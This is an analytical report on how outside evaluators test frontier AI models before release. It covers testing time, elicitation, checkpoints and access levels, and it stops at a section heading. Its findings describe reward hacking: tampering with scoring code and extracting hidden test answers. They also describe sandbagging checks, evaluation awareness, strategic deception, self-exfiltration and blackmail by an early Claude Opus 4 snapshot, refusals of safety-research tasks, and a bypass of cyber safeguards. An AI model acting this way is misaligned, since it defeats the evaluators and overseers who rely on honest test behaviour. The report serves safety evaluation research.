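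A fairer comparison keeps the evaluator and the developer the same. METR's testing time for OpenAI's models was 6 and 12 days in September 2024, 7 days for GPT-4.5, 15 days or three weeks for o3, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rose to its longest in mid-2025 and then fell slightly. For Anthropic's models, testing time stayed the same at one government institute and fell at the other. CAISI had a week with each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. AISI had eight calendar days with Opus 4.5, including six or seven weekdays, and three working days with Opus 4.6, about half as many. AISI's is the clearest case of shortening in the table, but it covers only one evaluator and two models.

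A shorter testing window also matters less if the model differs little from one the evaluator already knows. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force when it released Sonnet 4.5, a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than its predecessors. That meant either an improvement on automated tests in risky domains equivalent to four times the effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. Sonnet 4.5 fell below both thresholds, and Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 card that it may skip slow investigations, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model, for models that do not push the frontier.

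The rule makes sense in principle, because repeating every slow study for each small update would take up specialists' time confirming what they already know. But it relies on automated tests to detect when a model has become notably more capable, and AISI rates the accuracy of such tests as low. A model can also set a record on a particular test without being more capable overall. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, but on one of AISI's cyber ranges it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any model AISI had previously tested.

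Anthropic's rules cover its own assessments, and the company doesn't say whether they also determine how long outside evaluators get. If they do, policy partly explains a short testing window for an update. It would not explain why Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

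## What a short window does to the findings

Testers who run short of time don't cut every part of an evaluation equally. They normally connect their software to the model, build or adapt a scaffold, run the tasks, read transcripts of the model's attempts, discard attempts spoiled by a broken task or a cheating model, rerun some tasks and write up the results. They can't produce a report without connecting to the model, running tasks and writing, so the other steps are easier to shorten or skip.

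*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that more testing time reduces both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability that the model has, and false positives, where they overestimate one. It reasons that with more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them.

### The steps that go first

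Preparing before the testing window opens makes it faster to run the tests and write the report, but most of the elicitation still has to happen inside the window. In the method that AISI described after its first year, staff design, review and approve the tests, and draft the report, before they connect the model. The plan sets rules for elicitation but not the final prompts and settings, because staff can't choose those until they see how the model behaves.

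METR also had too little time for elicitation when it tested o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's caveat that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time", used only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. The METR time horizons that OpenAI reports, about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, are therefore better read as minimums than as the models' limits. METR's 15 days or three weeks was more than most evaluators in the published record had, so "relatively short" presumably meant short for what METR wanted to do.

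In 2024, METR had 12 days with o1-mini and 6 with o1-preview. It found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had already tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A developer needs that upper bound to know whether a model is below a danger threshold.

Elicitation can be thin even without a launch date. In 2025 METR tested six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba through a commercial service, so no developer's release schedule limited its testing time. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, for 1,048 attempts per model, but spent only about one workday eliciting each model's capabilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models. Elicitation takes staff time, unlike repeated runs, which computers can do overnight, and METR may have judged that these models didn't justify more of it. An unreliable interface also kept METR from giving Qwen2.5-72B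 a larger token budget. METR thought this was the only one of the six that might benefit substantially from one, so its score is probably too low.

Testers can also read only some of the transcripts. METR checked 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts for deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Only 31 came from RE-Bench, and the other 50 came from scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaviour. An AI monitor flagged seven transcripts, all of which staff judged to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in earlier trials, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged in a few attempts. METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample and hopes to check the reasoning in all its main tests in future. It doesn't attribute the small sample to a lack of time, though the two days between the bug notice and the draft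 left little time for a larger one.

### How long the runs take

Testers can also run out of time before the computing finishes. The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any evaluator's actual workload. Suppose that a test suite has 228 tasks, close to the roughly 230 that 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* gives for METR's suite. The model attempts each task six times and uses 5 million tokens per attempt:

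228 tasks × 6 attempts × 5 million tokens = 6.84 billion tokens

If the developer's interface processes 1 million tokens a minute, the suite takes 6,840 minutes, or 4.75 days of running day and night.

A tester with a week could run this suite once, leaving a little over two days for everything else, although some of the reading can overlap with the run. If the developer reported a bug on the fifth day, the tester could not repeat the suite before the deadline, because two full runs take nine and a half days. At 10 million tokens a minute, one run takes less than half a day and the problem mostly disappears. A higher rate limit can therefore help a tester as much as another week. Apollo's high-throughput access to GPT-6 Astra probably made 30,000 attempts possible in three days.

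Testing time also depends on the token budget. At the 32 million tokens per attempt that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the illustrative suite would take a month. METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens, so cutting the budget to that level would have reduced accuracy only slightly for this model. But METR could know that only after running the model with the larger budget.

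### What checking did to one estimate

METR published how two checks affected its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, so readers can see what an evaluator without time for those checks would have reported.

METR first checked for cheating, in which a model passes by exploiting the test, for example by tampering with the scoring code. METR used an AI monitor to screen 385 attempts. It flagged 27, and staff read those and judged 14 to be real cheating. Rescoring the 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

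Fewer than 4% of the attempts moved the estimate by more than an hour. METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. If some of the cheating was on the longer tasks, where honest successes are rare, a few false successes would shift the curve a lot.

The second check left out the seven faulty tasks that METR had found with the early checkpoint, which were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Without them, the estimate rose from 2 hours 42 minutes (the more exact form of the figure above) to 3 hours 28 minutes.

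| Cheated attempts | Seven faulty tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | Included | About 3 h 48 min |
| Count as failures | Included | About 2 h 45 min |
| Count as failures | Excluded | 3 h 28 min |
| Count as successes | Excluded | About 5 h 15 min |

An evaluator with no time for either check would have reported 3 hours 48 minutes, only 20 minutes above the estimate with both corrections. The gap was this small only because the two errors happened to be about the same size and in opposite directions. A model that cheated more, or a suite with more broken tasks, would have given a different result. Doing only one check gave an estimate further from the fully corrected one than doing neither.

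METR had good reason to keep 2 hours 42 minutes as its main result. It had looked for faults only in tasks that the model failed, so removing the faulty ones could only raise the estimate. The exclusions raised the time horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

Neither check changed METR's conclusion about risk. The highest estimate, 5 hours 15 minutes, was far below the 20 hours that METR used as an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might reach within six months. METR considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The same corrections could change the conclusion for a model close to a threshold.

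Checking for cheating took little time because staff had to read only 27 transcripts, but checking for faulty tasks took more reading. If METR had received only the final checkpoint, and the bug notice had still come as late as it did, METR would have had little time for this work.

Checking for cheating also matters when it is rare overall. OpenAI reports that METR detected cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts. But in one RE-Bench task, which asks the model to make a computation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. It sometimes replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero. A tester who looked only at the raw scores might have wrongly reported that o3 was exceptionally good at this kind of optimization, a skill relevant to AI research.

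### Models that can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes testing slower because the model may behave better in the test. Testers have to find out whether the model suspects a test. If it does, they have to make the scenario more convincing, or find a measurement that the suspicion doesn't affect, before they can rely much on a clean result.

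Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a summary of Apollo Research's testing that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

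The summary ends with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo could truthfully have published "no egregious misalignment found" on its own, but many readers would have taken it as reassurance.

UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and did report findings. It found no instance of the model sabotaging AI safety research in its tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than older models, but it was better at identifying tests when asked. It mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, against 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, against 62% and 72% for the older models and 50% for guessing. With a single conversation, it recognized a test 45.5% of the time, against 15% and 12.5%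 for the older models.

Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested is the quickest way to look for evaluation awareness, but a tester who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware than its predecessors. AISI listed evaluation awareness among the limits of its results, along with the small number of scenarios and the possibility that the model sabotages only very rarely, or only when it is confident it won't be caught.

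Apollo's "high levels" of stated awareness are hard to reconcile with AISI's 2.3%. The two organisations used different scenarios, and perhaps different checkpoints, which could explain the gap. If the scenarios contributed, awareness depends on the test as well as the model, and an evaluator can't assume that another's low figure applies to its own scenarios.

Making test scenarios more realistic takes research, and models can refuse to help with it. In one example from Anthropic, Opus 4.6 refused to write a tool for disguising test prompts because it said the tool would undermine safety evaluations. In AISI's tests, the model refused 26% of safety research tasks. This was a large improvement on 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5, but refusals still hinder testers who use such models to write their code.

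METR expects that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can easily recognize its tasks, and it says it has no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance. It relied partly on the model's results being consistent with the trend of earlier models, OpenAI's expectations and other benchmarks. This comparison takes almost no testing time and is reasonable for an incremental model. It would be much less useful for a model that was hiding a jump in ability, because its results would still fit the trend.

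### The odds of missing a flaw

A second illustration, also with invented numbers, concerns flaws that testers have to find by exploring. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding a model's flaw each day, regardless of what they did on earlier days. The chance that they have still missed it after n days is 0.95 to the power of n, which is 86% after 3 days, 60% after 10 and 36% after 20. Even with the 20 business days in the European code's benchmark, testers would miss the flaw more than a third of the time.

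Real days of testing are not independent, however. Testers often spend the first ones on setup. If they need five days to build the right tool, they cannot find the flaw in three days, and after 20 days they still miss it 46% of the time. Later days may be more productive, since testers learn how the model behaves and can combine small discoveries. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4 found concerning capabilities only after two months.

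Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose testers have a 10% chance per day of finding each of half the flaws, and their methods can't find the rest. The average daily chance starts at 5%, and after three days they will have missed 86% of the flaws. After 20 days they will have missed 56%, compared with 36% if every flaw had a 5% daily chance of being found. The extra 17 days help much less because the easy flaws run out and the same methods can't find the rest, so extra time is most useful to testers who have something new to try.

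### Whether later tests overturned early ones

The best evidence on short windows would come from testing the same model twice with the same methods, briefly before release and at length afterwards. METR's repeat measurements come closest, but METR designed them to update its tests, not to measure the effect of testing time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models METR had previously measured, using a new set of tasks and new software. The estimates changed somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. This is mildly reassuring about the original measurements, but the intervals are wide. The one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so its estimate could double without leaving the interval. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that the test is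 too noisy to separate models with obvious differences in capability. Noise this large could also hide a real loss from short testing.

Other corrections had nothing to do with access to a model. According to 4o4 AI, METR found a mistake in its statistical model, and fixing it reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. More days with each model would not have lowered the earlier figures, because finding the mistake required checking the analysis. OpenAI's correction of Astra's health scores after the launch was similar.

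These cases don't settle whether short testing windows hide dangerous capabilities. The stronger evidence is that METR, which tested o3, expected it to score higher with more elicitation, but a forecast is weaker evidence than a second measurement.

### What more days would have settled for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

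METR gives three estimates from the same data:

- With cheated attempts as failures, its standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Without the cheated attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheated attempts as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice between counting cheating as success or failure had changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.4. Discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, which mainly shows that the remaining data could not constrain the estimate.

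METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and relied little on its own test.

More time would probably have solved part of this problem. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Its staff could then have closed the loopholes, reworded the instructions and rerun the long tasks to get attempts without cheating. This would have taken several rounds, because each fix may expose another loophole. Running the unchanged tasks more often would have helped far less, since the model would probably have kept cheating in the same places.

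However, more time with the model would not have produced better long tasks. METR regards an estimate beyond 270 hours as well outside the range its suite can measure reliably. Even for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had very few tasks that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. It is better to write such tasks, check them and estimate how long a person would need before a model arrives.

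High reliability is harder still to measure. METR (2026) estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero. METR found seven faulty tasks, about 4%, among the 170 it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

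More days would also not have settled whether Sol hides its worst behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that a traditional evaluation before release cannot tell whether such a model has improved or is avoiding detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* quotes METR's earlier, more general point about o3, that capability testing before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself."

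## Which version of the model the testers saw

Even a long and careful test may cover a version of the model that is never released. Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it, then put it into a product with its own instructions, filters and tools. Some of these changes make the model more dangerous and others make it safer, so readers need to know which ones came after the test.

### What can change after the test

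| Change | What an earlier test probably gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Further training for ability | Understates what the released model can do |
| Further safety training | Overstates how readily the released model helps with harmful requests |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Either, depending on the instructions |
| Safeguards outside the model, such as filters | Overstates the risk from ordinary users if the filters were off; understates the risk if they worked in the test and fail in the product |
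| Reasoning effort | Understates ability if the test used a lower setting |
| Tools and scaffold | Understates ability if the product has better ones |

Ability does not rise smoothly during training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that scores on a 19-task test moved up and down between neighbouring checkpoints, from 14 passes to 18 or more. With so few tasks, a swing of four could be partly chance, but the developers shipped the checkpoints with the top scores. If a developer picks the best checkpoint of a run, a tester who received another one will usually have seen a weaker model. A code-editing tool is very different from a frontier model, but the same logic applies wherever a developer chooses checkpoints by score.

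A later checkpoint can also be worse in the area the testers examined. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better on tests related to weapons and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. It therefore included every snapshot's scores in the report for the people who decided on the model's safeguards, so a weak score from the final version could not hide an ability that an earlier version had shown.

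A checkpoint tested before safety training will answer more harmful requests than the released model, so early test results mostly look worse than the release. The exception would be training that teaches a model to behave well only when it suspects a test, in which case the early result would be more accurate.

The system prompt can change test results in either direction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that evaluators who know the prompt can tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because its instructions forbade an answer. Without the prompt, they may wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

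Reasoning effort can affect test scores more than a new model does. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more computation on each answer by working in parallel. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, OpenAI reports 31.0% for the older GPT-5.4 Thinking, 32.3% for GPT-5.5 and 39.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the setting added about five times as much as the new model did. The setting added less than three points on designing DNA sequences and nothing on picking out proteins that bind to a target. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good proxies for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk.

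### Earlier versions of o1 and GPT-4.5

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that the version they tested lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public model and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, worked on the remaining bugs and ran all the tests again.

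The missing mitigations probably made the tested version more willing to help with an attack than the released one, while the tool faults made it look less able, so the results are hard to interpret. On 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, o1 solved 45% in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's tasks for people with technical skills but no security expertise, it solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. The lower score could reflect a real weakness or the tool faults. The institutes thought a version better optimized for tools might do better on many of the tests, and their report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1".

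The same report's methods section describes the model tested as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which a reader could take to mean the released model. Only the limitations section calls it an early version.

METR, too, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, and OpenAI disclosed this in its system card. At least one commentator who read the card closely still assumed that METR had tested the final model, and a METR researcher corrected him.

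METR also spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, a kind of arrangement that critics faulted OpenAI for in 2025. According to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR ran quick experiments with a scaffold optimized for o1 and estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some of its own benchmark results, and METR's findings were in line with them, placing GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1.

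OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training, on early checkpoints, and again on the model it launched, but METR's 30-minute figure comes from an earlier version. The difference between versions probably had little effect on the risk assessment, because GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests and would have needed a large late gain to change the conclusion. It would matter more for a model near a threshold.

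### The snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo advised against deploying

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when questioned, and it tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

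Anthropic published the advice in the system card, along with its own account of what happened next. The findings largely matched what its staff had seen in the same snapshot. Anthropic attributed them mostly, but not entirely, to the snapshot's following harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. Early candidate models would plan terrorist attacks if a prompt asked for it. Anthropic then intervened over several rounds of training, including by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out. It believes the released model is about as cautious as earlier Claude models when a prompt asks for something harmful.

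Apollo's result considerably overstates this defect in the released model. Other behaviour changed less. If the model was led to believe that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the final version still largely behaves this way. Extreme acts of self-preservation, such as blackmail, were rare and hard to provoke in the final model but more common than in its predecessors.

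A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it strange that Anthropic obtained such advice and then did not hire Apollo again for the final version. The complaint has some force because, although Anthropic tested the final model extensively, the evidence that it improved on the problem Apollo found comes from Anthropic's own tests. Repeating Apollo's scenarios would have allowed a direct comparison. The commenter also praises the card overall and considers companies that neither admit such risks nor guard against them far worse.

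The early test was still useful because Anthropic could change the training afterward, and because staff may use early snapshots inside the company, where Apollo's advice also applied.

### Several versions of GPT-5.5

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes the outside testers' versions in several ways:

- SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints, with the system's biology filters off. They "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on that model.
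- CAISI and UK AISI each had "a representative launch checkpoint" and another that refused less.
- Apollo had a representative checkpoint of the final model and compared it with an earlier one.
- For its separate tests of the cyber safeguards, UK AISI had a version with a configuration problem.

SecureBio's ability scores are unlikely to be far off if the checkpoints it tested really differed only slightly from the released model. Its findings on caution are more likely to be off. It found that the checkpoints had stronger guardrails than OpenAI's previous leading model, and that they refused so often on one set of tasks that the analysis suffered. A small adjustment to refusal training could change both results without much effect on what the model knows.

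"Representative" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the checkpoint was the launch model under another name, or that OpenAI judged the two to be close enough. The baselines in Apollo's comparison also included pre-release checkpoints, of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The share of samples with remarks about being tested rose from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 to 22.1% for GPT-5.5, but both tested versions may differ from the public ones.

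The safeguard tests left a larger gap. UK AISI found a way around the cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then updated them several times. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because of the configuration problem in the version it received. OpenAI reports that its launch configuration blocked all the verified serious cyber attacks from outside red-teaming campaigns, but it describes those campaigns separately from AISI's work, so the result may not cover the weakness AISI found. Readers of the card therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account to judge whether the changes were enough.

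### The final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual restrictions, and to the model's raw chain of thought. Testing the final checkpoint removes the doubt that exists for o1 and GPT-4.5, since the model itself should not have changed between METR's tests and the launch. Conclusions about the released model require testing the right version, but the time horizon was still unusable because of the cheating.

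Even here, METR does not state in its summary which of the two versions produced the time-horizon data. This may hardly matter for software tasks, because a model seldom refuses them, but it would matter for tests of biology or cyberattacks.

### Early access against a matching model

An evaluator who starts early gets more time, but the model also has longer to change before release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, so the European code's 20 business days would have begun around 26 March. SecureBio started a week later, on 2 April, and the two checkpoints it saw already differed from the deployed model. A full 20-day window would have started with an even earlier version.

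The conflict depends on the launch date staying fixed. A developer could finish the model, give it to evaluators for four weeks and then release it unchanged. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose final checkpoint reached METR on 7 November 2025, this would have moved the launch from 19 November to early December. A two-week delay with every model would be a significant disadvantage in a competitive market. Still, a company can choose to accept it, and the argument for doing so is much stronger for a model with a large jump in ability than for a small update.

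Early tests are most useful to developers, who can still change the training in response. The public needs results on the model it can use, so even a long period of early testing does not replace a test of the final version. A short late test leaves the developer little chance to fix serious problems.

### Ways to soften the conflict

The most practical compromise is early access followed by a short retest. Evaluators do the slow work on an early checkpoint (building scaffolds, finding broken tasks, learning how the model fails) and rerun their automated tests on the final one. OpenAI did something similar with its own tests of GPT-4.5. The retest should also repeat any tests that gave alarming results the first time, such as Apollo's deception scenarios for Claude Opus 4, even if they are slow to run. The schedule also needs a few spare days to fix problems. AISI had an attack ready to try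 against GPT-5.5's updated safeguards, but a faulty configuration prevented the test.

Comparing the two versions on a benchmark is cheaper, and the developer can do it alone. The comparison needs more runs than one might expect. If each version succeeds in about half of its attempts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of attempts by each version. With 100 attempts each, the margin is 14 percentage points, and getting it down to 5 takes about 800. "No significant difference" can therefore mean that the versions are alike or that the comparison was too small to tell, and only the number of attempts lets a reader decide. Benchmarks of ability would also miss a change like the one in Claude Opus 4. Two snapshots could score the same on coding while one follows a harmful prompt and the other refuses it.

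A written account of the differences between the tested and released versions covers what a benchmark might miss. METR pioneered a similar method. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire. The same method could cover checkpoints, with questions about what training followed the test and whether it involved the fields the evaluator examined. But the evaluator has to trust the answers, and an honest developer can be wrong. Before somebody at Anthropic noticed that a dataset was missing from Claude Opus 4's training, an honest description of that training would have wrongly included the dataset.

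Testing after release leaves the least uncertainty about the version, because evaluators can use the same model as the public. SecureBio planned to test GPT-5.5 this way, with any differences to be reported as needed. Such testing comes too late to stop a launch, but a developer can still tighten safeguards or restrict access. Reports still need to state which version was tested, because developers update models after launch. OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 with the latest versions of its older models and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those published at their release. *Expanding External Access* recommends that evaluators keep stable access to one version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests.

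METR has partly moved away from judging single checkpoints. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Such a study covers whatever versions the developer is running, but it would not show customers what a particular release can do. METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

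### Wording that identifies the model

"Pre-release" and "earlier checkpoint" tell a reader that the tested model may differ from the released one, but not how. "Near-final" and "representative" add the developer's opinion that the difference is small. "Final checkpoint" is the clearest of the common labels, though it covers only the model and leaves open the system prompt, filters, reasoning effort and tools. A sufficient statement takes one paragraph. For an invented model, it might read:

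The evaluator tested checkpoint 7 from 3 to 20 March at the highest reasoning setting. The model had a web browser and a command line but no system prompt, and its content filters were off. The developer released checkpoint 9, after further training on coding and on refusing requests about biology. The public version has a system prompt, and its filters are on. From 25 to 27 March the evaluator repeated its automated tests on checkpoint 9, with 800 attempts on each version. Cyber scores rose by six points and biology refusals doubled. The evaluator did not repeat its manual red-teaming, so those findings apply only to checkpoint 7. It also could not check the developer's description of the training.

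A developer would lose nothing by disclosing much of this. The kinds of training in the second sentence are the most sensitive part, and a company could describe them in general terms without making the paragraph useless. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI already gives SecureBio's dates, the state of the filters and the plan to repeat the testing. To judge the biology results, a reader would still need to know what "slightly" covers, especially whether OpenAI changed how the model refuses.

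## What access was withheld, and who could review the findings

Even with the right checkpoint and plenty of time, an evaluator can see only what the developer's interface exposes and publish only what its contract allows. System cards sometimes describe the limits on access but rarely mention the limits on publication.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. They argue that none of these can fully replace another. An evaluator that knows everything about the training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) if it can't look inside the model.

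### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, and the developer can also supply a helpful-only version, switch off the filters, show the raw chain of thought or provide checkpoints from different stages of training. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the next token is chosen, and log-probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each possible token is. White-box access also lets the evaluator read and change the activations, the numbers computed in the model's layers as it runs, and use gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output.

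| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | How the public product behaves | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Prompts and outputs | That a dangerous ability exists, once a tester has found it | That no such ability exists, because nobody can try every prompt |
| Helpful-only version, filters off | Ability without refusals | How well the public safeguards hold |
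| Raw chain of thought | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a deliberate underperformance or a real limit | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Log-probabilities | How likely a given short answer is, from one query | Results on long tasks, which a model can complete in many different ways |
| Fine-tuning | A firmer upper bound on what a determined user could get | How the model behaves without the extra training |
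| Activations and gradients | Signs of knowledge or suspicion that the model doesn't express | Whether researchers have read those signs correctly |

Access to log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model would give a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample has a 37% chance of not seeing that answer in 1,000 attempts, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who has log-probabilities and already knows which answer to look for can get the figure from a single query. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this kind of access could partly make up for a short testing window.

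Access to the chain of thought is more useful when the evaluator can compare checkpoints. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an early and a late checkpoint from one long training run at OpenAI. The early one showed signs of evaluation awareness 2% of the time and the late one 20.6%. A tester with only the late checkpoint would have seen the high rate but could not have known that it rose during that run.

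Evaluators have wanted to do their own fine-tuning since the first pilots. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that ARC, where METR began, would need to do the fine-tuning and test the final version of GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge the model's emerging risks. Three years later, METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include fine-tuning.

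### What developers tell evaluators

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can share into four types: training data, the configuration of the released product, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. For each type, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure. For test results, minimal disclosure is a set of yes-or-no statements about what the developer found. Substantial disclosure describes the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure includes full internal reports and transcripts.

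Evaluators can sometimes work out information that a developer hasn't given them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, wanted to test models in a realistic copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They intercepted the program's requests to Anthropic's servers and used them to rebuild its tools and context management. These are part of the scaffold's design, which the taxonomy places at the comprehensive level, among the information that developers are least expected to share. They don't report whether they asked Anthropic for it. The method worked because Claude Code is a public product, and it would not have revealed anything about training data.

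### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and optional filters | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
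| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and filter responses | Adds product settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds data composition, scaffold design and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or launches that depend on the result |

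They believe the levels match three standards in the European code of practice, which they call "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". They also warn that the code leaves room for disagreement and that they relied on public accounts of access, which may be incomplete. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to that autumn may change this.

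AL1 requires 20 business days, which makes it more demanding than its description as basic assurance suggests. METR had only 12 weekdays between its first access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the launch, so that evaluation was too short to qualify as AL1. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at this level have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but elsewhere they consider 20 business days enough for both. The more convincing reason AL1 gives only basic assurance is that the evaluator can't fine-tune the model or look inside it.

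### What OpenAI gave METR

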